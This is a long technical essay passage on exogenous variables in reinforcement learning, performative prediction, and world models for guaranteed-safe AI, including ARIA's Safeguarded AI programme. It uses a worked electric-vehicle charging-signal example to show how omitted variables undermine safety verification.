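An exogenous variable that stays in the model is still easier to deal with than other variables. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the example of a reservoir. Tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the inflow minus the water released. An operator who knows this equation only has to learn about the inflow, which they can observe no matter how much water they release. They therefore don't need to try different releases just to learn about it.

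Maran and colleagues measure the benefit by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. For a standard algorithm, the leading term of the upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the product of the numbers of inflow levels, water levels and possible releases. For their algorithm, it grows with the square root of the number of inflow levels, apart from logarithmic terms. With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, their term is about 32 times smaller.

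The same property lets a modeller test a new policy on old data. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) evaluates policies by replaying stored records of the exogenous variables. A utility could replay ten years of temperatures against a new signalling rule, because the temperatures would have been the same under any rule. It could not replay the old overloads, or the old charging habits if owners respond to signals.

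Many variables are only approximately exogenous. Maran and colleagues note that a reservoir's surface can grow as the water rises, which increases evaporation, so the net inflow can depend on the water level. They consider this effect negligible if the reservoir's walls are nearly vertical and evaporation is small compared with the flow from the rivers that feed it. Their other example is an investor whose trades are assumed not to move share prices. This assumption is reasonable for one small investor but may fail if the same program trades for a million investors.

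Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies that ignore exogenous states need not be optimal. They also prove that any decision process with finitely many states, actions and rewards can be rewritten so that all its randomness is exogenous. In the charging example, suppose each evening has a random number between 0 and 1, and an overload occurs if that number is below the evening's risk. The signal affects the risk but not the random number. Calling a model's randomness exogenous is therefore a claim about the world only if the modeller identifies the random variable with something measurable, like rainfall.

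Whether the agent can observe the variable also matters. For example, a shop that has sold out does not know how many more customers would have bought the product. Wan and colleagues show that, in the worst case, regret is larger by a factor of about √r if the exogenous states are unobserved, where r measures the complexity of their effects. Since average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, an agent that cannot observe these states needs about r times as many trials to perform as well as one that can.

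### Learning to ignore the ducks

Variables like the ducks are hard to leave out because a camera supplies pixels, not a list of variables. A program has to learn an encoder, a function that turns each image into a small state and discards the rest. Efroni and colleagues show how earlier methods fail. Some learn to recognise real transitions and end up with a separate state for every arrangement of ducks. Others keep only what helps to identify the action between two consecutive images, so they ignore the ducks but can also merge places that the agent needs to tell apart. Methods based on bisimulation merge everything until the agent has found a reward, since all states look equally good until then.

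Their own algorithm identifies states by the paths that lead to them. It runs many sequences of actions and trains a classifier to predict from the final image which sequence produced it. If the classifier cannot distinguish two sequences, they lead to the same place, and the algorithm discards one. When the agent's own movements are nearly deterministic, the number of samples it needs does not depend directly on how many ducks there are or what they do.

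In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022), Alex Lamb and colleagues proposed AC-State, which also works without fixed starting points. It takes two images up to K steps apart and learns the smallest set of states from which one can predict the first action between them. Lamb and colleagues claimed that this recovers the correct states if K is at least the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another.

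*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives counterexamples. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between a loop that returns to the start in two steps and a loop that takes three, so there are four states and D = 3. Consider the middle state of the short loop and the last state of the long one. Four is the smallest number of steps after a choice at which the agent could be in either. With K = 3, AC-State therefore never has to distinguish these two states and can merge them. If it merges them and only one is dangerous, a specification written in terms of the learned state can't forbid that one alone.

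When the agent can return to each state only at multiples of some period, no value of K is always enough. Levine and colleagues therefore raise K to 2D² + D and add the closure condition to the training, so that the learned state and the action must predict the next learned state. In a maze with periodic movement and random distractors, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 runs, and the corrected method did so in 19. Both methods succeeded in all 20 runs in an ordinary maze, and Levine and colleagues accept that the failures are edge cases. A single state in which the agent can stay put prevents them.

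The corrected guarantee still holds only if the policy that produced the data ignored the exogenous variables and every possible transition had some chance of appearing. These conditions resemble exchangeability and positivity. The old charging operators would have violated the first condition if they had taken the weather into account.

The theory has had limited effect on practical performance so far. In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walkers and other robots from images with moving backgrounds and cameras. Simply imitating the recorded actions worked best overall. First training the encoder to predict actions did not help, though some kinds of pretraining did when expert demonstrations were scarce. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) found that measures of how similarly two states behave, a graded version of bisimulation, added little by themselves.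 *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which learns from consecutive images in continuous environments, explicitly does not claim that AC-State's guarantees carry over.

### The best policy can still be harmful

For safety, the main limitation of the theorem by Dietterich and colleagues is that the reduced problem preserves which policy is best but not how much harm that policy does. If half of all days are hot, the afternoons with air conditioning bring an average of 5.5 overloads per 100 days. Sending the signal every evening adds 11, for a total of 16.5. If the specification allows 12, a verifier that uses only the reduced problem will count 11 and approve the policy.

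A verifier could still use the reduced problem to check a specification about differences, such as that the system adds no more than 10 overloads per 100 days. If the signal is never sent, there are 3 evening overloads per 100 days, or 8.5 overloads counting the afternoons. The signal therefore adds 8 whether or not the afternoons are counted. This only works for expected totals. The theorem does not apply to the probability of three overloads in a row, because that probability is not a sum of a weather term and a signal term.

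In practice, the regression's estimate of r_exo can also include harm that the agent caused. Suppose, considering only evenings, that the old operators sent the signal on every hot evening and never on cool ones. The overload risk was 11% on hot evenings and 3% on cool ones, and the signal caused the whole difference. A regression on the weather attributes that difference to the heat, and the remaining harm averages zero. An agent that then experiments will still find the best policy, because subtracting any function of the weather from the reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But someone who interprets the remaining harm as the harm done by signals will wrongly conclude that the signals did none.

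Dropping the ducks looks safer because it preserves the value of every policy that uses only e, not just the best one. But a neural network that receives whole images may respond to the ducks anyway. Ortiz and colleagues note that agents trained on images are often brittle to small changes in the background.

Suppose that a charging system has a camera, that roadworks lasting for weeks are in view half of the time, and that the system has learned to send the signal only while they are there. In a model without the roadworks, the system sends the signal on a random half of all evenings. Even if that model includes U, it gives a probability of 0.10% for three overloads in a row, when the true figure is 0.20%. The roadworks affect the agent, although they don't affect the cars or the transformer. A verifier can avoid this error by checking every possible sequence of signals, which gives a bound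 of 0.40%, the figure for a signal every evening.

### Proving the absence of influence

To keep a variable but ignore the agent's effect on it, a modeller has to show that there is no such effect. An experiment that randomises the actions can only show that any effect is smaller than some limit. Suppose a utility sends regular signals for a month to 100 neighbourhoods where owners decide when to charge, and none switches to automatic charging. With 95% confidence, the monthly rate of switching is below about 3%. At 3%, the share of neighbourhoods with automatic charging would rise from 50% to 76% in two years, and the overload risk with the signal would rise from 11% to nearly 16%.

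To show that the risk stays below 12% for two years, the utility would need about 610 such neighbourhoods with no switches. Even this assumes a constant rate. If owners copy their neighbours, switching could be very slow in the first month and fast in the second year.

The algorithm of Dietterich and colleagues has the same weakness, because it tests one step at a time. If the action has exactly no influence on the next value of w, it has none on later values either, but an influence just below the threshold can accumulate over many steps. The test also needs records in which the actions varied for reasons unrelated to what came next, and Dietterich and colleagues leave open how best to explore to learn the split.

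A verifier could instead allow for a small influence. Suppose that, whatever happened before, an action can change the probability of any event involving the next value of w by at most δ. Then a model that assumes no influence gets the probability of any event over n steps wrong by at most nδ. With δ = 0.1% per evening, the verifier would add 3 percentage points to a bound for 30 evenings. Over a year, it would add 36.5 points, which would make most bounds useless.

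Nobody needs such an experiment for the weather, because a charging signal has no known way to affect tomorrow's temperature. That argument doesn't apply to charging habits, because the signal is meant to change when people charge their cars.

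## Predictions that change what they predict, 2020 to 2026

Forecasts can change behaviour too. If a traffic service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it and it fills up. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the outcome.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, argued that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the argument. Let p be the forecast and R(p) the outcome after p is published, both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. At p = 0, R(p) cannot be below p, and at p = 1 it cannot be above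 p. If R is continuous, the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

Suppose that when drivers are told that a share p of them will take a bridge, the share who take it is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If they expect the bridge to be empty, 90% take it. A forecast of 50% comes true, because R(0.5) = 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half of the drivers ignore it and act as though the bridge were empty, R(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p. A forecast of 50% is then followed by traffic of 70%, and the correct forecast would have been 64%. Jordan (1980) studied richer models, of markets under uncertainty, in *On the predictability of economic events* and found that a correct forecast may not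 exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecast can also come true because people believed it. Palacio-Vera considers people who do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run. If they fully believe public forecasts, a correct public forecast is possible even when nobody could have made a correct private one. A forecast that comes true is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster's model is right.

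### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The function D is called the distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues note that D(θ) is the distribution under an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. Data collected while one model is in use come from D(θ) for that model's θ only, so they may not show what distribution would result from deploying another.

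Writing the data distribution as D(θ), a function of the deployed model's parameters θ, assumes that deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times. If people adjust slowly to the model, D(θ) can only describe the data after they have finished adjusting.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that its deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. A developer can check stability by retraining on data collected after deployment, since a stable model is already the best fit to that data. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

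The strength of the feedback is the sensitivity, ε. The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference in the probability of a yes. If ε = 0, the model has no effect on the data.

### Why retraining can converge

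Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data distribution shifts for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The slope of the loss function must change by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters (γ-strong convexity), and by at most β when either the parameters or a data point moves by one unit (β-smoothness).

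To see why this works, compare two models whose parameters are a distance d apart.

1. Their data distributions are at most εd apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At any given parameters, the slope of the average loss therefore differs by at most βεd between the two distributions.
3. Where one average loss has its minimum, the slope of the other is at most βεd. Strong convexity then puts the other minimum no more than βεd/γ away.

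Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable model from every starting point, and the distance to it after k rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

For the loss ½(y − θ)², both β and γ equal 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Retraining sets the forecast θ to the average of the new outcomes, and under this condition that average always moves less than the forecast did. The theorem assumes unlimited data. In simulations with this loss and 10,000 samples, *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that the retrained model and the stable one soon become almost indistinguishable when ε is 0.01 or 0.05.

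Beyond the bound, retraining may still converge, but nothing guarantees it. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. No single forecast is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that a correct forecast exists doesn't apply here, because it requires a continuous response and this one jumps at ½. When higher forecasts raise the outcome, retraining can instead make the forecasts grow without limit. If the outcome averages 1 + 1.2θ for a forecast θ, retraining from zero gives 1, then 2.2, then 3.64, and so on.

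A small ε does not by itself guarantee that retraining converges, either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss, βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, is not strongly convex, and the outcome y always equals εθ. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is, because the best θ is always the endpoint opposite in sign to the previous θ.

### Retraining the charging system

Suppose that the AI system sends the low-price signal on a randomly chosen share q of evenings, and that automatic charging eventually spreads to a share 0.1 + 0.8q of neighbourhoods. The overload risk on an evening with a signal is then

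0.02 + 0.18 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 0.038 + 0.144q.

Because the system chooses evenings at random, the records give an unconfounded estimate of the risk under the policy in force at the time. We assume the utility has plenty of data and retrains only after habits have settled.

The simplest rule sends the signal every evening if the latest estimate is below the 8% limit, and otherwise sends only a few test signals. If the estimate is 3.8%, the system sends the signal every evening and the risk rises to 18.2%. The next estimate reflects this, so the system cuts back to test signals. Owners return to their old habits, the test signals show a risk of 3.8%, and the cycle starts again. Each estimate is right about the past period but badly wrong about the next one. A verifier that relies on the 3.8% approves a policy whose risk is more than twice the limit.

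Without the test signals, the system would never detect that the risk had fallen, and would stay switched off. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this kind of missing data, where a model's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

A smoother rule sets q = 1 − 4 × (estimated risk). Starting from the same estimate, it gives these results:

| Retraining | Estimated risk | Share of evenings with the signal | Actual risk once habits settle |
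|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 85% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 36% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 64% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 48% | 10.7% |
| After many rounds | 11.5% | 54% | 11.5% |

If an estimate changes by one percentage point, the share of evenings changes by four points and the risk by 4 × 0.144 = 0.576 points. Because ε = 0.576 is below 1, the estimates converge. The system then predicts the risk correctly, and retraining changes nothing. But the risk is 3.5 percentage points over the 8% limit. To stay within it, the system could send the signal on at most 29% of evenings.

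The rule q = 1 − 10 × (estimated risk), with q = 0 if the result is negative, has a stable point within the limit, at a share of 25% and a risk of 7.5%. But ε is now 1.44, and any small error grows with each retraining. The system ends up alternating between risks of 3.8% and 12.7%. Here, averaging each new estimate with the previous one fixes this, because the rule overshoots in alternate directions and the errors mostly cancel. Averaging would not help if the forecasts kept moving further in one direction.

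The pattern changes again if the utility retrains before habits have settled. If the share of automatic neighbourhoods moves a fifth of the way towards its long-run value each month, and the utility applies the all-or-nothing rule monthly, the risk moves between just under 8% and about 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an extension of the theory to such delayed responses, in which retraining also converges if sensitivity meets a suitable condition.

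### Accuracy is not safety

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is close to every optimal one if the feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. "Optimal" here means optimal for the loss the developer chose, so if that loss measures prediction errors, a model near the optimum can still cause many overloads.

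*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate forecasts are possible even when outcomes do not respond smoothly to the forecast. This matters because many decisions use thresholds. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can change what happens to a pupil.

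His algorithm chooses each forecast so that past errors tend to cancel, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n earlier forecasting rules at random for each forecast. Its average error, measured by a list of tests fixed in advance, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the example where forecasts jumped between 0 and 1, a predictor can instead choose between ½ and a number just below ½ with equal probability. The outcome then equals 1 in half of the cases, and the forecasts are right on average.

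The theorem requires that a forecast affect only the outcome of the case it concerns. It does not apply to charging signals, because signals on many earlier evenings change the type of neighbourhood in which the next signal arrives.

Perdomo also shows that accurate probabilities can be of little use. In his example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A predictor that mixes forecasts of 0.5 and slightly above 0.5 is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens about as often as forecast. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the largest of any forecast in this example. A forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.01, because the event then almost never or almost always happens, as forecast.

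If the event is an overload, these last two forecasts are equally accurate, but one causes an overload 99% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which finds patterns in current data, from steering, which changes the data. A developer who rewards a system for accurate predictions rewards both, and predictions that steer towards harm can be as accurate as those that steer away from it. Perdomo and colleagues' framework allows a loss that penalises harm directly, but minimising that loss requires knowing the map.

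### Measuring the feedback

Much of the evidence on retraining comes from simulated responses. For example, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but programmed the applicants to change their features in proportion to ε. Such an experiment can test whether retraining converges at a given ε, but it can't measure ε among real borrowers.

Online platforms offer better measurements. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2024 with a browser extension that changed the position of search results. Consistently ranking the top result lower could reduce its traffic by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a rough calculation of what this means for a website that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, with 70% of those visits arriving while it is among the top two results. If the effect is a fifth smaller in second place, Google can influence at least

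0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of that traffic. The shares of visitors are assumptions, but the main effect comes from an experiment.

The result extends from individual users to everyone only if one user's clicks do not affect another's. This is plausible for searches over a short period, but much less so for charging habits, which owners may copy from their neighbours. An experiment on a few households could therefore miss most of the feedback.

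Without an experiment, a researcher can record the predictions and use them as an extra input when modelling outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues used this method in 2023 to study a system that warns Wisconsin schools about pupils likely to drop out. If the warnings work, a prediction of high risk should itself lower a pupil's risk of dropping out.

The method has to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the pupil's characteristics, on which the prediction is based. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this is possible if, for instance, the predictions were suitably randomised. It is not possible in general if each prediction was a continuous function of the recorded characteristics with no random element, because pupils with the same record then received the same prediction. An AI developer who wants to estimate the map later should therefore store every output and add some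 randomness from the start.

### A bound instead of invariance

Super exogeneity requires that the risk on signal evenings stay the same when the utility changes how often it sends the signal. A bound on sensitivity lets the risk change, but limits how much it changes for a given change in signal frequency. That limit is often sufficient for a safety proof.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner bound the loss that a new model would have if deployed. This loss is at most the new model's loss on data from an earlier deployment, plus Lε times the distance between the new model and the one deployed earlier. With several earlier deployments, one can use whichever gives the lowest bound.

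Two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance but give very different probabilities of exceeding a safety limit. Suppose a transformer overloads above 100 kilowatts and a new model raises the load from 99.9 to 100.1. The distribution has moved by only 0.2 kilowatts, but the probability of an overload has gone from 0 to 1. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) therefore measures sensitivity by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The paper studies methods that predict a range and guarantee that the outcome will fall inside it with a chosen probability. It finds that this guarantee is impossible when the sensitivity is 1 or more, and that even below 1 the feedback limits how good the guarantee can be.

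For the charging signal, suppose that the utility knows that raising q by one percentage point never adds more than 0.2 points to the risk. (The true figure is 0.144.) It first sends the signal on 20% of evenings and, once habits have settled, measures a risk of 6.7%. For any higher share,

risk ≤ 6.68% + 0.2 × (q − 20%).

This bound stays within 8% up to a share of 26.6%, so the verifier can approve an increase to that level. There the utility measures a risk of 7.6%, which justifies a further increase to 28.4%. If the utility repeats these steps, the share approaches the safe maximum of 29% without the risk exceeding the limit, provided that the utility allows for sampling error and waits for habits to settle each time. If the utility had proposed going straight from 20% to 90% of evenings, the bound would have been 20.7%, and the verifier would have refused.

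### What one must know to get a bound

A sensitivity bound has to hold for every policy the system might adopt. Measurements under past policies can give a lower bound on the sensitivity, but they cannot rule out a stronger response under an untried policy, such as sending signals every night. Moving in small steps protects the utility only if it also has reason to believe there is no sudden jump ahead.

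Even when it is fair to assume a constant rate, measuring it takes a lot of data. The earlier comparison of signals on 10% and 20% of evenings could not rule out a 4.3 percentage point increase in risk, which is a rate of 0.43 points for each additional 1% of evenings. At that rate, going from 20% to 90% of evenings would add 30 points to the risk.

*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) proposes a definition of sensitivity that is easier to calculate, based on comparing one model's prediction errors on data from two deployments. This is useful for studying whether retraining converges, but it is a poor substitute for a bound on harm. A model that always forecasts a 50% chance of an overload has an average squared error of 0.25 whether the true risk is 3.8% or 18.2%, so this measure would show no change between the two.

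One can also fit an equation to the map, such as the straight line 0.038 + 0.144q, and use it to predict the effect of a new policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this needs far less data than exploring without a model, but that more data removes only the sampling error. If the equation has the wrong form, that error remains. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also covers methods that guard against a set of possible maps. These methods resemble Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion to list possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and in both cases the list may be incomplete.

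The mechanism sets some bounds. For example, no change of habits can push the risk above the 20% of automatic neighbourhoods. The operator also controls part of the feedback. In the smoother charging rule, ε was the product of the rule's slope, 4, and the owners' response, 0.144. Anyone can read the slope from the system's code, and the operator can reduce it, but the response depends on the owners and can't be read from the code.

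## Safety world models, 2024 to 2026

A proof that the charging system is safe therefore needs a model that either predicts how owners respond or allows for every possible response. Dalrymple and colleagues make this a general requirement. Their world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects by allowing for more than can really happen. A model that allows any charging habits is less precise than one that predicts them, but a proof that holds for all habits also holds for the owners' actual habits.

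Under this requirement, a modeller can omit the colour of the cars but not U (whether most cars in a neighbourhood charge automatically on the signal). Noticing that U is relevant is the hard part, and it depends on how the model is made. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models into levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table applies their levels to the charging signal.

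| Level | World model | What happens to U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Nobody sees that it is missing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A simulator trained on the old logs predicts a risk of 5.6% |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people can compare with models from the scientific literature | It appears if the learner gives enough weight to hidden causes |
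| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | An expert who knows about charging apps adds it |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The physics covers it, along with everything else in the neighbourhood |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | It can take any value |

A single system can mix levels, with strong models of its sensors, for example, and weaker ones of social behaviour.

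More data does not always help at Level 2. Suppose the learner considers two causal models that fit the old logs equally well. The true model gives a risk of 11% under do(X = 1), and the model without confounding gives 5.6%. The logs therefore don't change the probability the learner assigns to each model. If it starts with 50% on each, it will estimate a risk of 8.3% however many evenings the logs cover, and the verifier will reject the signal because the limit is 8%. If it starts with 30% on the true model, it will estimate 7.2% and the verifier will approve the signal.

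At Level 4, the modeller starts from physics and proves that the simplifications are safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such models as still challenging to construct. Dalrymple and colleagues write that even perfect physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on the initial conditions. For example, a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells, and a signal's safety depends on how owners have set up their cars.

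### Sound abstractions

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that never rules out anything the detailed system can do. Let f be the rule that gives the probabilities of the next detailed state, and g the corresponding rule for the simplified states. Let a be the relation that links each detailed state to the simplified states that can represent it. The abstraction is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

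where the semicolon means "followed by". On the left, the detailed system takes a step and the modeller simplifies the result. On the right, the modeller simplifies first and the simplified model takes the step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side must allow for everything on the left.

A simplified model of the charging signal that omits U is unsound if it gives a risk of exactly 11%, because the detailed model, which includes U, gives a risk of 20% in an automatic neighbourhood. The simplified model is sound if it allows any risk from 2% to 20%. The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows such a range because a world model can return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. Lumpability, the condition for merging states exactly, would require the two risks to be equal. A sound abstraction can omit U even though the risks differ, but its predictions are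 less precise.

Proving that a model is sound is circular in the same way as proving that a Markov blanket makes a variable irrelevant, because both proofs require someone to already have the detailed model, f. Nobody has a detailed model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing people's possible behaviours without assigning probabilities. This can still produce a sound model, but only if the list includes whatever people will actually do, and without f nobody can check that it does.

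### The probability that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the model. They give a simple example in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, it will then meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. A guarantee of 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000. Testing would need about 300,000 independent steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that ε is this small.

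When a model omits a variable, tests on old data may measure the wrong ε. In the old logs, the charging model predicts overloads on 5.6% of signal evenings, and they occur on 5.6%, so its measured error is zero. Once the AI system chooses when to send the signal, the risk is 11%. For a yes-or-no outcome, one can take ε to be the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, which is 5.4 percentage points. Over 30 evenings, this would reduce the guarantee to 19%. Even 19% is too high, because the formula needs an ε that holds whatever has happened before. After several overloads in one neighbourhood, its cars almost certainly charge automatically, so the true risk is close to 20% and ε is about 14 percentage points.

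Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sampling to estimate how far a neural network's probabilities for a set of theories are from the correct probabilities given the data. This measures error in the calculation, and would not reveal that every theory in the set omits U. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites evidence that world models can be learned with measurable abstraction error. But an error measured on experience from one policy may not apply to another policy.

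The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates prediction errors during deployment and uses them to correct the system's assessment of which states are safe. A similar method could detect the effect of U. After 200 signals in different neighbourhoods, the utility would expect 11 overloads and see about 22, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The method can detect the effect only after the extra overloads have happened, which may be acceptable for overloads but not for a harm that must not happen even once.

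### Can anyone build a good enough model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause its landing software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%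 of the risk. He also doubts that anyone could measure the initial conditions, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes.

One commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had made the task harder than necessary. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years, but the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can produce certain known pathogens.

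The dispute over omitted variables is clearest in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. A defender of the framework said that the world model only has to predict the variables relevant to the safety specification, for the outputs the AI system may produce. A sceptic replied that these variables can depend on arbitrary intermediate ones, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. The defender answered that one can prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate, and prove a cryptographic protocol secure, under certain assumptions, without modelling its users.

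These examples work because the specification already fixes what reaches the system from outside. The proof about the bridge assumes a given magnitude and does not cover how likely such an earthquake is. An engineer could prove that a transformer in good condition will carry 100 kilowatts for an hour at 20 degrees without knowing about charging habits. But the specification for the charging signal limits the probability of an overload, which depends on how often the load gets that high. For specifications like this, the sceptic is right that intermediate variables matter, although that does not mean every variable does.

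Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They responded that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but a model cannot make explicit an assumption that nobody has thought of. They also argued that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This is less convincing, because the knowledge could exist in a form that no human can audit. The argument also applies only to planned harm, and the charging system can change people's habits without any plan to do so.

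Three publications from 2026 discuss what evidence would show that a world model is good enough. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that prediction errors affect safety by influencing decisions, since an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Accuracy in general is therefore not enough. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that knowing poor visibility goes with more collisions is not enough for an engineer to predict how safety will change if visibility deteriorates. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends validating a model for its intended use, which resembles the econometricians' view that a variable is exogenous only for a particular purpose.

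### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

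In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to be developed without that team.

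ARIA then cancelled a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main area for demonstrations. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency considered the need for guaranteed tools most urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple also said that feedback is much faster in information technology, and suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration.

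In the new programme thesis (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026), Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the overall change. AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. Ammann also thinks cybersecurity offers unusually good prospects. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Energy grids and other physical systems remain possible applications as the tools mature.

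The move to cybersecurity makes omitted variables easier to deal with, although none of the reasons above is that world models of physical or social systems had proved too difficult. A proof about a firewall's code can cover every possible incoming message, so it doesn't need a model of the people who send them. A proof about the charging signal has to either model the people who receive it or allow for anything they might do.

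Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. It also aims to express specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the charging signal, that comparison is the difference between the risks under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0). The difference is 8 percentage points, but the estimate from the logs is 1.4.

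### Auditing the charging model

An auditor could check whether the charging model leaves out anything important by going through the criteria one at a time. The table is for a model with the signal, the neighbourhood type, the transformer's load and overloads.

| Criterion | Claim | What could refute it | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak exogeneity | The rule for sending signals carries no extra information about the overload risks | Evidence that someone tuned the rule using unrecorded knowledge of the risks | A rule in code that uses only logged data and chance |
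| Back-door criterion | The recorded variables block every confounding path between signals and overloads | A randomised trial that disagrees with the adjusted logs | Randomised signals, or a complete log of the system's inputs |
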